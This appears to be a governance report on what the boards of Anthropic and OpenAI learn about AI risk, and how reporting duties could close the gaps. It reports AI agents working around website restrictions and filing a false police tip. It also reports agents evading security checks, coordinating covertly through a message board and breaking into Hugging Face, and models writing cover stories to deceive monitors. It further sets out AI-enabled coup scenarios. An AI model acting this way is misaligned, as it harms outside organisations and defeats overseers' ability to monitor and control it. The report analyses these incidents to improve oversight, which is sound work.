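In November 2026 Anthropic reached a conclusion about its models that its directors would want to know. One threshold in the RSP concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice their previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. GovAI had described this as "a very high bar".

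Anthropic warned in an amendment to the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it announced that it had done so, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. Still, a director who read only the report on Mythos 5.2 would have had the wrong impression of whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

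The RSP does not require anyone to notify the board when Anthropic reaches a threshold, though the next Risk Report must cover it. In this case, the share offering probably did more than the policy to inform the directors. Under US securities law, directors can be liable for false statements in the documents a company files to sell shares, unless they can show they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's directors therefore had a personal reason to ask how managers had reached their conclusion.

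The threshold should also improve later reports. Once it is crossed, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. Its Risk Reports are supposed to include notable findings. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. Because Anthropic based its decision on future models, it could argue that no current model triggers this requirement. The trustees could settle the matter by requesting a review themselves.

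### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

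In one of the incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the case.

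It is not publicly known when Anthropic's directors or trustees learned of the tip. For however much of the two months Anthropic itself was unaware, nobody could have told them. After that, the RSP offered four possible routes, none of which was certain to work:

- **Prompt notice:** Anthropic has to tell the board quickly about a confirmed breach of the policy that poses a material safety risk. A model can misbehave without anyone breaching the policy, and a company that considered the impact minimal would probably not have called the risk material.
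- **Quarterly update:** This covers employees' reports of possible breaches. The tip would appear in it only if somebody had reported it as one.
- **Risk Report:** The August report probably came out before Anthropic detected the tip. The next was due between November 2026 and February 2027.
- **Briefings:** The trustees' regular briefings cover safeguards, so they might have heard this way. The policy gives the directors no such briefings.

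The directors may well have known before October 9 anyway. Anthropic was about to file its prospectus, and it is hard to believe that its managers would admit to misbehaviour on government websites without warning the board. If managers did warn the board, they showed good judgement, since no written rule clearly required them to.

The next Risk Report should mention the decision to cut off internet access, because the policy requires Anthropic to report notable changes in its safeguards. It need not describe the police tip. The August report also shows why directors might have overlooked a problem with Haiku 4.5. Its long section on misbehaving models concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", and gives about one page to all the others. This focus is sensible for finding catastrophic risks, but a less capable model's behavior can still reveal that evaluations have unsafe access to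 the internet.

A rule triggered by what a model did would have worked better than one triggered by somebody breaching a policy. It could require Anthropic to tell the safety and risk committee within a few days whenever a model acts on an outside organisation's systems without permission. Narasimhan and Liddell could then have seen that a test had reached the outside world without having to judge how serious the false tip was.

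### The arguments for and against the structure

Anthropic argued for the trust on the grounds that the law does not make the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) directly accountable to the public. It said the trust would give directors a reason to balance stockholders' financial interests and the public benefit properly when the company's decisions affect people far beyond it. The trustees lose nothing if a delayed release costs Anthropic money.

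Anthropic's prospectus justifies the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reports. The claim has some merit with regard to information, because the founders who work at Anthropic can see test results and question researchers directly. Less is therefore lost between the people who know about a danger and the people with power to act on it. But the founders also gain the most if the company grows, so their knowledge is not a substitute for independent oversight.

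Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is a strong check on AI risk. He sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety, partly because of the trustees' expertise. Others worry about Anthropic's new shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety.

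Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Anthropic blacked out the figures in the public exhibits. If a delayed launch made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. Dario Amodei would have to weigh that when deciding on a release, and the directors cannot judge his decision properly unless they know how close Anthropic is to missing a target.

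The trust could respond to a bad decision by replacing its four directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had comparable power in 2023, and most of them lost their seats after using it. Anthropic's trustees would probably have better evidence than they had, since the trustees receive written risk assessments with the staff's criticisms attached and can order an outside review. But the Risk Report, their main source, reaches them only after Amodei has approved it. METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models and found it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

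## Do boards know who can use the most capable models?

Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's safety reviews mainly cover what models can do. There is much less evidence of what directors learn about who can use them. In the clearest case of a board hearing about an access problem, OpenAI's executives told directors in April 2023 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messages. There is little or no public evidence that directors receive regular figures on access by employees, business partners, selected customers, the armed forces or AI agents. Board papers are confidential, so directors may know more than outsiders can tell.

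### Employees and unreleased models

A developer's employees are the first people to use a new model, and they now have far better models than the public does. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

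Mills's sources are anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But Mills also points to public evidence of the gap. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a version of Claude that the company had not released.

Directors could know less about a model if the company keeps it internal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may never review a model that the company does not plan to release, and no customers or outside researchers will find its faults. Anthropic's directors depend less on releases for information, because the company's policy requires a risk analysis of some unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for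 more security.

No public document shows that either board receives a count of the employees who can use, modify or copy an unreleased model. The briefings for the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cover safeguards, so they might include this count. Several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If the employees are right, directors who rely on those executives will underestimate the risks too.

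### Who should decide on internal use?

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes treating internal use as a decision in its own right, with a separate overseeing board to make it. The process would have four steps:

1. The company tests a model before employees start using it. The tests check for dangerous abilities and for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers do not share.
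2. An internal deployment team restricts access according to the results and sends a technical report to the overseeing board.
3. The overseeing board decides whether anyone in the company may use the model. If it agrees, it writes a policy on who may use the model and for what.
4. The team enforces the policy with logs, alerts and automatic lockouts. The overseeing board reviews how people use the model and audits their permissions, especially after a near miss.

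Access would depend on need. Security researchers with the right clearance might get full access, while product and sales teams would get little or none. The same tiers would apply to AI systems, and access would narrow as models became more capable. No employee could run a large fine-tuning job unmonitored. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves, and people can use it to remove safeguards.

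Apollo borrowed part of this idea from chemical regulation. An American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical without the usual notice must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency. The application must state the maximum number of people who may receive the chemical and explain how the test differs from full commercial production. A board could require the same information about an unreleased model. Managers would propose a ceiling of, for example, 300 users, and the directors would later compare it with the number of active accounts, which requires no technical knowledge of the model.

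Other parts of the proposal are harder to put into practice. One is a limit on the share of critical code that an internal model may write by itself, but developers that use AI to write most of their code are unlikely to accept a low limit. Another is a daily review of internal use, which independent experts with other jobs could not do without full-time staff.

The overseeing board could also be weak if the company appointed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges that others might overrule or disband such a board, and cites what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023. The proposal would send information to employees who use the model and to government agencies, but it does not list the company's ordinary directors as recipients. Unless they also receive a copy of the overseeing board's decisions, they could end up knowing less than they did before that board existed.

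OpenAI may not need a new body, because the SSC's authority already covers development. Managers would have to bring a model to the committee before employees began using it, rather than shortly before its release.

### Partners and selected customers

One of OpenAI's directors learned only by accident, in a hallway, that its partner Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India. There is no public evidence that the board's Safety and Security Committee now receives a list of partners with early access.

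Restricted releases create a group of users between partners and the general public. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, its model with advanced hacking abilities, too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June 2026 it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included power, healthcare and communications companies, and producers of code that many other organisations use.

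Anthropic declined to name the new participants. It may have had a good reason, since attackers could use a list to choose targets, but that does not justify withholding the names from directors.

The number of organisations with access is also a poor guide to the number of people who have it. If each of the 200 organisations gave 25 people a login, 5,000 people could use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Directors would need to know roughly how many users there were, whether they included contractors, and who could revoke their access.

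Directors would also need to weigh the benefits of wider access. Each new participant can repair flaws before criminals get a similar model, but it also gives intruders another way in. Going from about 50 organisations to 200 changes that balance enough for directors to want to discuss it. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's directors or trustees discussed it. The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain transfers of a powerful model, but a transfer probably means handing over the model itself rather than giving a customer a login.

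### The Pentagon contract

In February 2026, the Pentagon was publicly disputing Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported on February 27 that OpenAI's employees had heard at an all-hands meeting that their company was negotiating with the Pentagon. Late that night, Sam Altman announced an agreement letting the Pentagon use OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

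The next day, OpenAI defended the deal, saying it had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the contract barred use of the technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would control how it deployed its tools, and employees with security clearances would work alongside government personnel.

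No public evidence shows whether the SSC reviewed the contract. The committee's right of approval covers actions on safety and security, so it applies to the contract only if the contract counts as one.

OpenAI could not easily argue otherwise. When Altman announced the agreement, he said the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were among "our most important safety principles". The contract sets out how the armed forces must respect those principles, which makes it more than an ordinary sale.

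The timing may have made a review difficult. If the negotiations were as quick as they appeared, the committee might have had only a few days to read the terms, and a regular quarterly meeting would have come too late. But OpenAI may have started negotiating well before it told employees, and committees can hold special meetings.

Directors will also struggle to find out what happens under the contract. A director without a security clearance probably cannot see what the armed forces ask the models to do. OpenAI's cleared employees are the people most likely to notice a breach, but secrecy rules might prevent them from describing it to the board. Directors could still ask how many employees monitor the work, whether any have reported a breach, and who at OpenAI can suspend the service.

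Anthropic's directors almost certainly knew about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. It is less clear whether managers consulted them before deciding which military uses to refuse.

### AI agents

An AI agent can have more access than the employee who started it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests treating an AI system as a user with its own identity and permissions. The company's logs would then show which agent opened a file or used a password, and a board could receive figures on agents' access in the same form as for employees.

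After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was briefing the SSC on new restrictions in its research systems. This is the best public evidence that directors at either company receive information about what agents can access, but the briefings came after the incident. It is unclear whether the committee had seen a list of agents' permissions before then.

Even a detailed list could mislead directors. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people and software monitoring them. If so, a report that the company monitors 85% of its agents would overstate what it knows, because some of them might be deceiving the monitor. Directors would also need to know how often the monitor catches bad behaviour that testers plant.

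### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article.

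*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting that April and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Digital Trends, they thought this was unnecessary because the hacker had taken no data belonging to users or partners. They also believed that the hacker was acting alone and had no ties to a foreign government.

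The directors therefore learned of a serious security failure from management. It is not known how much detail they received or whether they agreed with the decision not to call the FBI.

The intrusion later prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo in which he wrote that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). Even if the executives were right about this hacker, a spy could exploit the same weaknesses. It is unclear from accounts of the memo what the board did about it.

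OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information. The timing does not prove that OpenAI was punishing him for going to the board, but his colleagues could see that he lost his job after warning the directors about security, which might discourage them from doing the same.

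His memo shows why it is useful for employees to have direct access to the board. Executives had told the directors what happened and why they considered it minor. Without his explanation of why it might not be, the directors would have had little reason to question the executives' judgement.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, without authorization on the day the company announced it, and they used it regularly afterwards. Bloomberg reported this in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on an anonymous source and documents.

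One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic or was a contractor himself, and the others guessed where to find the model online. According to Fortune (2026), they based this guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story on April 21.

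Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that the incident affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It is unclear how the investigation ended, when Anthropic first noticed the group, or whether anyone told its directors or trustees.

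Anthropic's statement does not rule out that it learned of the intrusion from journalists. If it did, nobody could have warned the board earlier. A list of approved customers would not have helped either, because the intruders were not on it. Finding them required comparing the list with the accounts using the model.

Developers' safety frameworks put a lot of emphasis on preventing the theft of model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 frameworks it examined cover the subject. Anthropic has said that its trust can make sure the company's leaders have an incentive to provide "nation-state level security". But the Mythos group got in with a contractor's access and a good guess, and it did not need the weights because it could use the model where it was. Managers could have truthfully assured Anthropic's directors that the weights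 were secure while strangers were using the model.

### Could a few people use their access to seize power?

The Mythos case shows the danger of letting too many people use a powerful model, but letting too few use one is also dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

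People who attempt a coup today need help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove this obstacle. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Loyal replacements:** political or military leaders replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalties:** someone at a developer builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which armies or governments later use.
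- **Exclusive access:** a few senior people at a developer or in government keep superhuman abilities to themselves, for instance in hacking, weapons development and persuasion.

A board's knowledge matters most when access to a model is exclusive. Suppose a chief executive could set thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on a private project. Outsiders would not know the model existed, so they could not prepare for what it might do. The board could dismiss the chief executive over the project, but only if it found out about it.

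The Forethought report therefore recommends that developers share information about what their models can do and how people use them. It also recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no group has sole access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a similar danger and suggests developing "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model could help with a coup and whether it would do so.

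Some of the conditions for exclusive access already exist. Developers have models much stronger than those the public can use. They also keep versions with weakened safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. Training a model to refuse illegal orders might therefore not stop an insider who can use one of those versions.

But the argument depends on other conditions that are missing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have powerful unreleased models, so neither has sole access to advanced AI, and a government threatened by one company could turn to the other. Armies and governments still depend on people. The argument also concerns AI that surpasses humans in most fields, and Mills reports that the companies' internal models have not reached that level.

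Secrets are also hard to keep. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about the companies' unreleased models, but many employees knew about those models. A project run by three executives and a large number of AI agents would have far fewer potential witnesses. Such a small group might do great harm without taking over a country, for example by disrupting power supplies or communications at a critical moment.

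The argument is a good reason for directors to ask how the most senior people use unreleased models, even though a coup of this kind does not look imminent. Ordinary access reports might miss such use, because managers usually design them to catch junior employees and outsiders. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are also directors, so a report on their use would have to go to directors who do not work for the company.

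Restricting access by need, as Apollo recommends, can make this problem worse. If only 11 people can use a model, there are fewer opportunities to steal or misuse it, but also fewer colleagues to notice if one of the 11 abuses it. A company can reduce this conflict by letting more people know about a model than can use it. Hundreds of employees could know that it exists and what it can do, and the independent directors could see a log of what the 11 users did with it.

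The main objection is that wider knowledge makes leaks more likely. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system and stole messages between employees, but not a model. A competitor could learn from a detailed account of a new model which research had succeeded, and a foreign government could learn what was worth stealing. Other developers might also move faster and take less care if they heard about a large advance.

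The risk of leaks is a strong objection to publishing technical details, but a weak one to informing directors. Anthropic's board has seven seats, while at least 200 employees receive its unredacted Risk Report, so informing the directors adds few people who could leak. A company can also tell directors how many people can use a model without explaining how it works. Directors may, however, be easier to hack than employees, because many work elsewhere and read board papers on devices that don't belong to the company. A company worried about this could show them the most sensitive pages at its offices.

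## Which reporting duties would bring missing facts to a board?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to report on their models' risks, but mostly to governments and the public. A company's lawyers can file a report with a regulator without showing it to the board. The clearest duty to inform directors is a Californian rule about anonymous disclosures by employees. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to try to set up a reporting system, but leaves the design to them.

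### Who has to be told

California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet them.

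| Law | Who must be told | What | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation |
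| SB 53, staff disclosures | The company's officers and directors | Anonymous disclosures and the company's responses | At least once a quarter | No set fine |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act | New York State | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

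Illinois's SB 315, which resembles the laws in California and New York, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will help directors only if they see the full findings.

SB 53 requires companies to send the state summaries about internal use of their models, a subject on which directors may know very little. Companies do not have to give their boards a copy, so state officials could know more than the directors about the risks of an unreleased model. Companies could send directors everything they send the state, on the same day, with almost no extra effort.

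SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

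The break-in at Hugging Face might fit the last category. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI could argue that evading a security check is not deceiving the developer. A board told only about incidents that met this definition might not have heard about the most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed.

### California's rule on staff disclosures

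SB 53 also added a section to California's Labor Code that requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's other rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

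If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person. This rule would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever kept his memo about Sam Altman secret from Altman. The other directors would now be entitled to see such a disclosure if it concerned a qualifying danger. Altman would have no right to see it, although the law does not expressly forbid the company to show it to him.

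The rule covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed something alarming might not be covered. A general complaint that security was poor might not qualify either. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security e-mailed them directly, and the rule did not require the executives to forward those e-mails to the board.

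Quarterly sharing is also slow. If an employee had reported the Hugging Face agents on June 28, 2026, the directors might not have read the report until late September. The law does not specify who must send it to them.

The $1 million penalty does not apply to this rule, because the two are in different parts of the law. Employees can sue, and a court can order the company to comply and pay their legal fees. But they may not be able to tell that the board never received their disclosure, since the monthly updates cover only the investigation and the company's response.

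It is also unclear which OpenAI directors must receive the disclosures. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. If the disclosures go to the board of OpenAI Group, Zico Kolter should also receive them under the 2025 agreements. If they go only to the people who run the subsidiary, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might not see them. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are neither officers nor directors, so SB 53 does not require the company to share anything with them.

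### The European rules

The EU's Code of Practice covers boards in more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign are expected to make a supervisory body, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. Someone must also assure that body that the company's safety processes work. These provisions make clear who is responsible for oversight but set no deadline for telling them about a particular incident.

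A company can also assign this oversight to a board far from the research. At OpenAI, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks "for EU purposes". The Irish company is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in Europe, but OpenAI trains and tests them elsewhere. A director of the Irish company would depend on the same managers for information as a director in California, and would probably have less contact with them.

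The Next Web points out that the European duties apply once a developer puts a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale, so OpenAI may not have had to tell the AI Office what the model did.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, its rules for complying with SB 53 and the European Code, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for most of these risks. In the highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable.

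Not For Private Gain calls the framework a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Besides its narrower coverage of internal models, the group identifies three differences:

- **Stopping work:** the older framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. The newer one contains no such rule.
- **Outside testers:** the older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations. Under the newer one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input.
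- **Internal experts:** the older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer one treats the group mainly as a source of recommendations.

The first criticism is slightly too strong. The newer framework lets OpenAI approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI should not approve it otherwise. But the framework does not specify a capability at which work must stop, so the decision depends more on managers' judgement.

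In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI risks a penalty under SB 53 if it breaks its newer framework, but it has not made the promises in the older Preparedness Framework legally binding in the same way. However, SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could still violate the law if it advertised the Preparedness Framework and ignored it.

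Anthropic did much the same. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP contains Anthropic's most detailed promises to inform its board and trustees. Gallagher draws on findings from the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the companies.

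OpenAI's newer framework requires staff to tell directors very little. Staff must show the SSC and the Irish board any material changes to the framework. A separate response plan governs who should hear about an incident, and the framework mentions only "appropriate internal teams" and, if the law requires it, the authorities. The framework therefore gives the SSC no clear claim to be told when an incident occurs.

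OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence to its framework that promises to notify the SSC. California's attorney general could then enforce the promise, because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks. If OpenAI later removed the promise and the change was material, it would also have to publish and justify the change. But companies have a reason to keep such promises out of legally binding documents.

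### What a duty to inform directors needs

A useful duty would specify what triggers a report, what the report contains, when it is due, who sends it, who receives it and what happens if nobody sends it. SB 53's rule on staff disclosures doesn't name a sender or specify a fine. The European Code assigns oversight to a board or similar body but sets no trigger or deadline for telling that body about incidents.

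The trigger is the hardest part of a reporting duty to write. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A trigger should describe something staff can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, so that they don't have to decide whether an event is "critical".

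OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, a watchdog alleged that the company had released it without the safeguards this rating required and had broken SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. According to Gallagher, it argued that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

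A trigger should also have few automatic consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its thresholds created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing one could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. If the only consequence is that directors get a one-page report, staff have less reason to persuade themselves that the trigger wasn't met.

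OpenAI is already writing suitable reporting triggers for its staff. The planned list in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes attempts by a model to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause a test and which teams must take part in the response. Reports of the same events could also go to directors.

One page is enough for a first notice to the board. It should cover what happened, which model was involved, what the model could access, whether the activity is continuing and what staff do not yet know. It should also name whoever decided to let the activity continue and include any disagreement.

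New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident to the state, and the same deadline would suit reports to directors. Staff will often get details wrong this early, so the duty should let them correct a report later without penalty. California's SB 53 lets companies amend their incident reports, and it excuses inaccurate statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A reporting duty should name one officer, such as the head of security, to notify the board, and a substitute in case the notice concerns that officer. When a duty belongs to the whole company, each team can assume that another has dealt with it. Neither officer should need the chief executive's approval to send the notice.

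Reports would go to a small committee, which can respond faster than a full board. At OpenAI this would be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the board's safety and risk committee, with a copy to the trustees.

Other developers may not have such a committee. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to create a board committee on safety and security. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and wanted the law to address the problems that had led these companies to invent their own conflict-ridden structures. Directors at every AI start-up would then have a known place to receive warnings, even if its founders did not want a safety committee.

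A committee only receives reports, so the proposal would still need a rule requiring someone to send them. A law for start-ups would not cover Alphabet or Meta, and it would need to define "start-up" carefully, since Anthropic is now a listed company. Corporate law also varies by state, so a company that disliked the requirement could reincorporate elsewhere.

A fine on the company may not be enough to enforce a reporting duty. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, so SB 53's maximum penalty equalled about half an hour of sales. The officer responsible for sending the notice would probably worry more about losing a bonus or a job. A board can write that penalty into the officer's contract without waiting for a new law.

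### The warning of June 27

The Hugging Face incident shows how much it matters what triggers a duty to report. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders advised that a cybersecurity evaluation could continue, even though they had found its agents using a software service as a message board and as a route into the company's research network.

The table applies the same 72-hour deadline to four possible triggers, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

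| Trigger | Date it was met | Directors hear by | Position in the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | About May 26 | About May 29 | Six weeks before the attack |
| Staff suspect unauthorised activity | June 27 | June 30 | A week before OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations |
| Staff confirm that agents have taken over an internal system | July 5 | July 8 | A day after evaluations resumed |
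| Staff confirm harm to an outside organisation | July 20 | July 23 | Ten days after the attack ended |

A notice on June 30 would have reached the SSC while there was still time to intervene. The original test was still running then. The agents later crashed the service, staff rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The directors could have insisted that nobody restart the tests until someone had explained the message board. The agents reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

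If the rule had required notice only after harm to outsiders was confirmed, the directors would have heard too late to prevent any of this. Requiring notice once a takeover of OpenAI's own systems was confirmed would have been only slightly better, because the notice could have arrived on the day the agents got out.

The notice might also have helped OpenAI's managers. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, and an officer who had signed the notice about it a week earlier could have told them. Written notices to the directors can therefore help information reach other teams as well as the directors themselves.

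It is far from certain that a notice would have prevented the attack. It would have understated the danger, because staff did not learn until July 5 that agents had gained administrator access to the service on June 26. It would also have included the experts' advice that stopping was unnecessary, which a part-time director reading it just before a national holiday might well have accepted. But the SSC could at least have asked why agents in separate tests were writing to one another.

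The earliest trigger, forbidden internet access, would have given the directors the most time and required the least insight from staff. The team that noticed the message board in late May also saw cases of such access. Under a rule based on internet access alone, the team would have had to report them even without understanding what they meant.

### The main objections

A rule that required reports based on suspicion could send directors too many false alarms, because a developer running thousands of agents will get many alerts that turn out to be harmless. If the SSC received 300 notices a month, its members would soon stop reading them.

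The number of serious cases appears manageable. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. Suspected cases would outnumber confirmed ones, but a committee could probably read a few one-page notices a week. Staff could list less serious alerts monthly, with the reason for dismissing each one.

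Any alert about an agent crossing a security boundary should go to the directors within 72 hours, even if staff think it harmless. The people on duty on June 27 thought theirs did not justify stopping one test, so they would probably have put it in the monthly list if urgency had depended on their judgment. This rule will produce some pointless notices, but the burden is small compared with what OpenAI already accepts for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

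Lawyers may object that written warnings give shareholders evidence for lawsuits. To avoid creating that evidence, managers might telephone the directors instead of writing, or describe a model's escape as "unexpected network activity".

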